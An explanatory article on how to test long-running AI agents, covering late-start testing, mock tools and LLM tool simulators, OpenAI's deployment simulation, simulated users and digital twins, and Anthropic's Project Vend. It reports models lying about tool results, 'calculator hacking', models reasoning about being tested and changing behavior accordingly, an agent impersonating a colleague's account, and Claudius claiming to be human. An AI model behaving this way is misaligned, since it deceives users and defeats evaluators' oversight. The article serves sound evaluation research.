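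Despite these results, testing can still be practical for a purchasing agent, which does not need to be nearly as reliable as a flight-control system. If the company accepts one bad month in 100, about 300 clean, independent months are enough. Those months take 150 hours to run if all the copies run at once and the empty waits are skipped, provided that the 3,600 suppliers exist. The number of months needed rises in proportion as the acceptable rate falls. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of one in 100 takes 299 clean trials, while ruling out one in 100,000 takes 299,572.

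### Starting on day 30

Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that if the failure rate changes over time, the tester has to put the system into a random state from each point of interest and test it from there. They meant this as a further difficulty, because it multiplies the testing, but for an agent it can also save time. In the illustration with shape 3, a copy that has reached hour 700 without failing has a 1.5% chance of failing in the next ten hours. A thousand copies that start at hour 700 would produce about 15 failures in ten hours, compared with 0.001 for a thousand fresh copies.

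To start the purchasing agent on day 30, the tester loads the notes, mailbox, open orders and stock figures it would have on that day and lets it run from there. This state can come from a recording of an earlier version's month of work, or the tester can construct it by writing plausible notes and emails. OpenAI does something similar with chat models when it has a new model continue real past conversations. A late start works well when the failure depends on what the state contains, not on how it came about. The tester can load the note that gives a supplier's delivery time as 5 days, add an email in which the supplier gives it as 15, and see within minutes which figure the agent uses.

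A study of failed runs suggests that the starting states need to contain mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error behind the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before its effect became visible was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those cases none of them acted on it. A tester who writes a tidy day-30 state leaves out the early errors that such agents failed to correct. However, these runs were much shorter than a month, many only about ten steps long, and an AI model, Claude, did the classification.

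The saved state also has to include what the agent has changed in the world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns until the run ended. If a tester copied only this agent's memory into a fresh version of the company, the agent would still act as if it had asked Alex, but the renamed account would be gone. Restoring the agent's state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

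A tester can copy a simulated company along with the agent, but not real suppliers. A salesman who never dealt with the agent won't remember its orders, even if the agent's mailbox contains a record of them. If the test instead starts from day 30 of a real month of dealings, the salesman can continue only one version of them, but a hundred copies of the agent started from that day would each send him a different next message.

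A late start can also mislead when the tested model would never have reached the state. The chance of a failure on day 30 is

P(failure) = Σ P(s) × P(failure | s)

where the sum runs over all the states s that the agent might be in by then. A late start measures P(failure | s), the chance of failure from a given state. P(s), the chance of getting into that state, depends on what this particular model does during the first 29 days. Suppose that an agent starting with the wrong delivery note goes on to make a serious mistake 40% of the time. If the old model wrote such a note in 20% of its months, this state contributes 8 percentage points to its failure rate. If the new model does so in only 2% of months, the contribution is 0.8 points, and a tester who uses the old model's frequencies overestimates it tenfold.

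The error can also go the other way. A new model that negotiates more boldly might sign a year-long contract in its second week, which no earlier version did. None of the recorded states would contain that contract, so the test could not show how the agent copes if the price of steel falls while the company is tied to the old price. The tester could let the new model work through the first 29 days with simulated suppliers and start the test from the states it reaches. Those states would include contracts the new model tends to sign, but only on terms the simulated suppliers accepted.

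## Can mock tools stand in for live services?

Large suppliers often sell through a web service, so the purchasing agent may send its orders to a program rather than a clerk, using an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An agent tested on the live service orders real parts. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a page about a software library for testing agents, lists further drawbacks: live services limit how many requests a tester may send, sometimes go down, and may expose private data. Testers therefore often use a mock tool, a stand-in that returns prepared or generated answers. A mock can answer at once and put any date on its answer. Its fidelity is how closely its responses match those of the real service.

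### One order, three mocks

Suppose the agent orders 400 shaft seals at £4 each, £1,600 in all, for delivery on day 10. On day 9 the supplier's service moves the delivery to day 16. Only 300 seals arrive on day 16, and the supplier refunds £400 for the other 100.

The simplest mock gives the same answer every time it receives a given kind of request. If it answers every status request with "on schedule", the test never includes a late delivery of the seals. A tester can prepare a series of answers (on schedule, delayed, partly refunded), but the mock moves to the next answer with each request, regardless of the date. An agent that checks its order three times on the first morning would be told of the partial refund before the seals were due.

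A stateful fake keeps records and changes them over time. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) calls programs that imitate how a real system develops "temporal fakes". Each contains a state machine, which is a list of possible conditions and the rules for moving between them. In a fake supplier, the order would move from "accepted" to "delayed" when the simulated clock reached day 9, and the program would calculate the refund from the number of missing seals.

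One Thoughtworks team built temporal fakes of the hardware in a large data center to test its monitoring software. Without buying the hardware or overheating a real chip, the team could make a simulated chip overheat or a network link fail repeatedly, control how long and how severe each fault was, and check that the right alarms went off. Thoughtworks says AI coding agents have made such fakes much easier to build, but warns that a fake that no longer behaves like the real system creates false confidence.

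In a tool simulator, a language model writes the answers the real service might have given. The Strands Agents library intercepts the agent's request and passes it to the model with a description of the tool and a record of what has happened so far. The library then checks the format of the model's answer and updates the record. A tester can describe the starting situation in plain English and let several tools share one record, so that a refund made through one tool appears in another.

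| What the agent does | Fixed answers | Stateful fake | Tool simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: orders 400 seals | Returns the prepared acceptance, even if the agent ordered 4,000 | Stores the order and schedules the delay | Writes an acceptance that fits the order |
| Day 9: checks the delivery date | Returns the prepared date | Returns day 16, because the rule for the delay has taken effect | Returns a delay if the tester described one or the model makes one up |
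| Day 16: claims for 100 missing seals | Returns the prepared refund, whatever the claim | Calculates £400 and records it | Probably writes £400, but may record it wrongly |
| Day 20: checks the net cost | Returns the prepared figure | Returns £1,200 | Returns £1,200 if the model has taken the refund into account |

The stateful fake does the arithmetic correctly every time but handles only the cases its programmer thought of. If it gives refunds and the real supplier gives credit towards the next order, it will be wrong in every run. The tool simulator can answer a request nobody planned for, such as splitting the delivery between two factories, but its answer is based on what suppliers plausibly do, which may not match what this supplier does.

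### How well a language model keeps the books

ToolEmu, an early tool simulator described by Ruan, Dong and colleagues in 2024, used a language model to simulate tools in tests of an agent's safety. Researchers have since trained models specifically to simulate tools. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), for example, covers more than 7,000 real APIs. Judging the agent's actions can be hard even when the simulated tools work well. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that people disagreed about whether some tasks in the ToolEmu collection were harmful, and raises the question of whether unblocking a website is always unsafe.

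Tool simulators are worst at keeping track of changes, which is what the purchasing agent most needs them to do. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, the model received the tool's code and the complete records from before the call, and had to predict the tool's reply and the new state of the records. When the call changed nothing, every model got the records right at least 97% of the time. Accuracy was much lower when the call changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the records exactly right in 22% of calls that made one or two changes, 8.5% of those that made three to six, and 4% of those that made seven to twelve.

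In the group with three to six changes, the same model still got the tool's reply exactly right 76.5% of the time. A simulator can therefore confirm the £400 refund correctly but record the wrong balance, and the agent may not encounter the error until days later. These figures may understate the accuracy of current simulators, because Liu and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning and counted only exact matches. But many tool simulators have neither the tool's code nor its full records, which may make them less accurate.

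*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) reports much better results on a looser standard. A language model acting as judge compared each simulated answer with the API's specification and the earlier simulated answers, not with what the real service would have returned. It accepted 96.0% of 26,716 answers from 1,000 successful runs, but only 88.7% where the answer had to reflect an earlier change. The average run had about 27 calls. If errors were independent, about a third of runs that long would have no invalid answer (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33). Errors probably cluster in certain runs, so the real share may be higher.

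Some of these errors may not affect the test's result. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model classified agents' attempts at multi-step tasks as successes or failures. It correctly classified 96.7% of the successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, and 87.5% of the failures in both cases.

Testers can also limit how much the language model has to make up. *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses simulated tools written as program code, which reproduce a real server's own error codes, while the method it compares them with returned generic error messages. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) searches stored requests to real APIs and their answers for a similar request, and 78.9% of the answers that reached the agent were exact copies of stored ones. If a request differs in meaning from all the stored ones, the simulator returns an error, so an agent may fail because it tried something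 sensible that was never recorded. Stored answers also don't change with the date, so a steel price would be the same on day 1 and day 30.

Even a small gap in a mock tool can make an agent do worse. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that did not support the site's usual syntax for searching by user. Agents kept using that syntax, so the test penalized them for searches that would have worked on the real site.

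### Outages, limits and changed interfaces

Live services also break, and a test with a mock that always works does not show how the agent handles failures. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) called the APIs in ToolBench, an older test that relied on thousands of live online services, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available, and some because the caller lacked authorization. Published ToolBench results became impossible to reproduce within months.

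Guo and colleagues replaced the live services with a virtual server. It first looks for a stored answer, then tries the real API, and only if both fail uses a language model to generate an answer from the documentation and up to five real examples. When they switched off half of the working tools, agents' scores hardly changed. That stability helps a researcher compare models over several years. But a developer can't use the server to find out what the purchasing agent does when a supplier's website goes down, because the server still returns an answer.

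Guo and colleagues also asked three people to compare real and simulated answers from 70 APIs, and they had trouble telling them apart. But the simulated answers only had to be plausible. Any reasonable number would do for today's temperature, for example, whereas an agent deciding whether to buy steel today needs the actual price.

Live services can fail in several ways during the purchasing agent's month. A supplier's site may be down for an afternoon, or it may limit the number of requests per hour. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes a temporary limit, after which the agent can retry, from a suspended account, where retrying is useless. A password or access pass may expire. The supplier may also change the interface, for example by renaming the field "delivery_date" to "ship_date", and a mock built from last month's documentation will still accept the old name.

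*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates faults that an agent can read from those it has to infer. A renamed field produces an error message that describes the problem, but a wrong value in the right format, such as a price of £41 instead of £4.10, produces no message. Each fault occurred once in these experiments, about halfway through the task or later, whereas a renamed field on a live service causes errors until somebody adapts the agent.

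Testers can add faults to a mock, but they have to choose the mix of faults, and published mixes differ widely. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, which an agent can often overcome by trying again later. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix on problem reports for 1,774 public tool servers. Permanent faults, which recur until somebody fixes them, make up 91.3% of that mix, and transient faults make up less than 1%. An agent that keeps retrying would therefore do much better with the first mix than with the second. Neither mix measures how often services fail in daily use, and Iannillo and colleagues note that people tend to report faults that persist.

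With faults from this mix, the average score of agents on 25 tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Iannillo and colleagues used two of OpenAI's open models, and the larger one handled the faults no better than the smaller. The agents still completed more than 90% of their runs, so a tester who counted only completed runs would have missed most of the damage.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

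All these mocks start from situations that a tester has chosen. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, starts instead from what users have actually asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for chat models in five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
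2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, labels each reply for every known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the rates.

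The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts some weeks after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

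Deployment simulation predicted the direction of changes in misbehavior more accurately than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered 13 cases, all involving kinds of forbidden content, in which the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they could not predict a direction. Without these three cases, deployment simulation would be correct in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

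OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from deployment simulation differed from the actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. That accuracy is useful, but for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well and took much less work. Deployment simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

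The simulation's forecasts were much more accurate for some behaviors than for others. The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 198.2. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11 would have been a better guess. The method might still have helped with this behavior earlier, because Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

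OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs tests that deliberately provoke rare and serious failures.

### Was it the history or the environment?

A forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice. In the forecast, it continued conversations that people had had with GPT-5.2. In a second simulation, it continued conversations they had had with GPT-5.4 itself. If F is the rate of misbehavior in the forecast, S the rate in the second simulation and P the rate in real use, then

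P/F = (P/S) × (S/F)

P/S reflects errors in the simulated environment, such as a web search that returns different results from the live one, because P and S come from the same model with the same kind of history. S/F reflects the difference in histories, since the model and environment don't change between S and F. Suppose F is 10, S is 12 and P is 30 per 100,000. The environment then contributes a factor of 2.5 and the histories a factor of 1.2, so P is 3 times F. If one ratio is above 1 and the other below, the two effects partly cancel in P/F.

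The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had not generated the replies through the same software as ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. The choice of past conversations also matters because rates vary from week to week, even within one release, so they suggest using the most recent ones.

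Outsiders can't see those conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore use it for a rough comparison of models.

### When the model can act

Replacing one reply is harder when the model is an agent, because producing that reply can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to restore the outside world exactly as it was, but that an unreleased model acting on live systems may cause the data leaks or damage the test was meant to predict. The purchasing agent's developer has the same problem, because nobody outside the supplier can restore its stock records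 to last Tuesday's state, and an untested agent with access to the real ordering service can spend real money.

Williams and colleagues turned to a tool simulator and tried it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The record of the original run. If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any outage. This helps less when the new model goes about the task differently.
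- A copy of the program code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run the agent's commands on this copy and return the real output, as long as they don't need anything from outside.
- A database of tool calls and answers from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's answers usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up but not change them.

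They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. They also had GPT-5.4 redo its own runs with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

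The 49.5% figure measures realism, and a realistic answer can still be wrong. If the agent asks whether a file exists, both "yes" and "no" look real. The judge and the simulator were also based on the same model, and the researchers tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, so a different judge might detect things this one missed. The check on misbehavior rates is stronger evidence because it compares outcomes, but it used a model already in use, which would tend to repeat the calls in its own records.

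Coding is also a favorable case because much of what a coding agent works with is files, which the developer can copy. The purchasing agent depends on a supplier's ordering system that its developer can't copy, so the most reliable of the four aids is missing. Read-only access to that system would show how many seals are in stock today, but not whether the supplier would hold 400 of them for a new customer.

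### From one reply to a month of work

Deployment simulation replaces only the last turn of each conversation, and everything before it comes from an earlier model. In the coding test, that turn can be long, but it still starts from the earlier model's history. The method therefore can't show how often the new model would get into each situation, a weakness it shares with tests that start late from another model's records.

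In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This is reassuring for chats, in which the user supplies much of the history. It is weaker evidence about an agent that works for weeks, because most of what the agent reads on day 30 results from its own earlier decisions. A test of final turns also can't show how a supplier reacts to the new model over several orders, which would take simulated people rather than mock tools.

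A failure rate per reply also doesn't translate directly into a failure rate per month. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 35 of every 100,000 replies and writes 400 replies a month, which averages 0.14 incidents a month. If the incidents are independent, about 13% of months contain at least one. If they instead come in runs of ten, because the agent builds on its first false statement, only about 1.4% of months are affected, but each of those has around ten incidents. Both cases give the same failure rate in a sample of single replies.

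### Can the agent tell that the service is fake?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. An agent that behaves well only because it has noticed that a tool is a mock would pass the test but might misbehave in real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a given conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others oversee or score its work.

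| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy takes the conversation for a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in tests of ability |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The separate copy mostly recognized traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Real conversations lack these features, so the simulation's low figures are plausible. But those figures come from single replies in chats that GPT-5.2 itself had conducted. An agent that works with mock tools for a simulated month has many more chances to notice something odd.

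*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) lists cues that revealed one such simulation, in which agents looked after the crew of a habitat. The sensors' timestamps counted up from zero, two readings had the same time, and people had placeholder names. After the researchers corrected these details, the agents stopped describing their surroundings as a simulation in their reports. The researchers note that this does not prove the agents believed the habitat was real.

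Newer models often question whether the services in a test are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident involving that Anthropic model, tested several models in simulated environments. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often treated a service as simulated at one point and as real at another. All models except GPT-6 Astra said more often that a service was real than that it was simulated.

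It is less clear whether such suspicions change what a model does. In *SayDo* (2026), a test in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or dangerous tasks that look like tests may be easier to recognize as dangerous. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct behavior might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. Suspecting a test can therefore raise or lower the measured failure rate, so testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

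## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Many small suppliers have no ordering service for a mock tool to imitate, so the purchasing agent writes to a clerk. A tester who can't wait for the clerk's reply may use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person an agent deals with. The name comes from tests of customer-service agents, where that person is a customer, but the same method can simulate a clerk, a salesman or a loan officer. A simulated clerk replies within seconds and can deal with 300 copies of the agent at once. The test is informative only if an agent that does well with the simulated clerk also does well with the real one.

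### What goes into a simulated user

The tester gives the language model written instructions, usually with four parts. For the clerk at the seal supplier, they might be:

- A persona, which covers who she is and how she writes. She has worked in sales for twelve years and answers in one or two lines.
- A goal. She wants to sell 400 seals for as close to £4.10 each as she can get.
- Hidden facts, which she reveals only in certain circumstances. She has just 300 seals in stock, which she admits if the agent asks about delivery, and she would accept £3.85.
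- A stopping rule. The conversation ends when the two sides agree on an order, when she loses patience, or after 20 messages.

The agent sees none of this. Each time it sends a message, the software gives the model these instructions and the conversation so far, and the model writes the clerk's next reply.

τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline, works this way. In one of its tasks, a customer has placed an order for more than $1,160 and then notices that the card has only $1,131 of credit left. The customer asks whether the agent can split the payment between two cards. If not, the customer wants to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest versions, and as a last resort to cancel the order. At the end, a program checks whether the shop's database is in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer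 all the required information.

How hard such a task is depends partly on the simulated customer. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent averaged between 0.644 and 0.796 out of 1, depending only on which simulated user it dealt with. The simulated users' most common fault was giving away information too early. There were 480 cases of this in about 2,600 runs, but it hardly affected the agent's success rate. Straying from the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by about 51 points on average. A tester who looks only at the agent's scores could therefore miss the more common fault.

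### The same tasks with real people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave τ-Bench's shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for nearly every group they compared and gave each person four tasks, which they expected to take 35 to 40 minutes in total. The agent in every conversation was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

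Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the result depended on which model simulated the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who saw a gain of about 9 points between two versions of an agent would probably conclude that the agent had improved.

For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many of five runs the agent passed with GPT-4o as the customer, from none on the hardest tasks to all five on the easiest. The agent's overall success rates were fairly close, at 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated customers but completed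 them 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks probably explains part of the gap on the hardest ones. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance does not explain the gap at 60% well. The agent completed 67.8% of all the shop tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so if a task scored 60% by chance, its true rate was more likely to be above 60% than below. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task can change a figure a lot.

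The simulation also matched some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Americans who mostly speak Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and 33.4% with AAVE speakers aged 55 or over. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

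Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but in only 24.5% of those with people. The customers' own mistakes and misunderstandings usually caused the failures with people. A developer who relied on the simulation would spend time making the agent more accurate when it mainly needed to cope better with confused customers.

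Changing the simulator's instructions did not solve the problem. Simulated customers had used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as people. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use fewer, its results came closer to those for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but moved further from those for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English.

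### Customers who make it easy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

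Zhou, Sun and colleagues call testing with simulated customers an "easy mode". A simulated customer tends to give a full name, an email address and an order number in the first message, while a real one may just ask for help with a return. Of the messages people sent, 29% were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. People also complained when the agent made mistakes, whereas simulated customers often politely suggested another approach. An agent tested only with simulated customers gets little practice with vague or irritated people.

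Language models that are stronger in general use are not always better at simulating customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined measures of behavior, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely simulated customers match real people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ahead of several models that are stronger in general use. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some of its behavior became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

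Another approach is to train a model specifically to behave like a user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants perform much worse with simulated users trained on real people's conversations with assistants, and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also found lower success rates for agents with four such models, lower even than with real people. But they think these models played the role badly; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low score for the agent therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic, because an incompetent simulated user also lowers the score.

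Even the comparison with people depends on what counts as success. The people who had played the customer thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-Bench's program recorded as failures, and they judged 33% of the recorded successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program can be too strict, because it accepts only one final state of the database, but a customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order. In both studies, the people were paid to play a role and had none of their own money at stake.

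### Approving work that does not exist

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took 351 real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects they wanted for themselves, such as websites, games and designs. From each session they extracted a profile of the user's goal, requirements, manner and stopping conditions. Using these profiles, they had simulated users repeat the projects with other agents.

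One real user had asked for a name, a logo, a description and a banner for a YouTube channel. In the simulated version, one agent produced the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user had repeatedly asked for an image in 8K resolution. The simulated user had this requirement in its profile, but gave it up and approved a much smaller image.

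This fault is especially damaging in a test of long-run failures. When the parts with the wrong thread size arrive on day 24, a real mechanic would find that they do not fit and complain. If a simulated mechanic accepts any delivery described as complete, the agent never has to deal with this delayed consequence of its mistake.

For some purposes a tester needs only to know which agent is better, not how often each one fails. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is

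τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best of the six simulators reached 0.67, which means that, if there are no ties, it ordered 30 pairs as real users did and 6 the opposite way. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and usefulness reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs in the same order as real users and 10 reversed. Such rankings can help a developer discard weak agents, but relying on them to choose between two good ones is risky.

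Checking the simulators is also difficult. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into their simulated users, such as favoring one agent, stopping early or approving broken work. Three published sets of quality checks each detected only five or six of the faults. None detected the favoritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for normal ones. The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults. Their measures of group behavior did no better than guessing at distinguishing a normal batch of simulated users from one in which only half approved broken work.

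### Twins of individual people

A tester could try to do better by modelling the actual clerk from her old emails or a long interview. Researchers have used language models to simulate many real people this way and compared the simulated answers with the people's own. They often call these simulations digital twins, although most are built once and not updated with new measurements.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, money and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to hiring. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.20, so the twins'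 answers accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers (0.20² = 0.04).

The twins' accuracy scores were higher but just as disappointing. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, one given no information about them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the twins' apparent accuracy therefore came from general patterns in how people answer.

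Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the revised version of their paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September 2026. On questions from a long-running American social survey, the model matched the person's answer 60.4% of the time when given only demographic facts, and 72.8% when given the interview and other survey answers. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the model with the fuller information matched their answers about 92% as often as they did.

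Correlations from different studies of twins are not always comparable. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across questions for each person. Most people like holidays more than tax returns, so a twin that gives the typical answer to every question can score well on that measure without any information about the individual. The revised study also includes a high correlation that could mislead. When the model had only demographic facts, its estimates of personality traits had a correlation of 0.73 with people's own scores, but its average error was the same as if it had given everybody the sample average.

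For the purchasing agent, the most relevant results come from five economic games, in which people decided how much real money to share, entrust to somebody else or put into a common pool. The long interviews did not make the predictions of these choices more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.28 for a guess of the sample average. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players tended to choose whatever earned them the most. Bargaining over seals is more like these games than a survey about religion or politics, and a simulated salesman of this kind might never hold a price for an old customer out of loyalty.

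*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the original version of Park and colleagues' study tested questionnaires and set tasks, not conversation or change over time. A twin could report all the clerk's opinions correctly and still react quite differently from her when the agent disputes a third invoice in a month.

### A simulated year and a real shop

Most of these comparisons involve single conversations or sets of questions. The best-known longer comparison involves a vending-machine business, which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has both simulated and helped to run for real.

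In the simulation, Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs the business for a simulated year, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Each model is run five times, and its score is the average amount of money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

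Five runs can show that a model usually makes money, but not that it rarely fails badly. A model with no disastrous year in five runs could still have a 45% chance of one, because a model with that chance would avoid disaster in all five runs about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The final balance also doesn't reflect misconduct that doesn't cost the business money.

The real business began in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, where a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, as a failure. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

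In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep records of customers and suppliers, and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic lists the research requirement among the most effective changes because it led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times.

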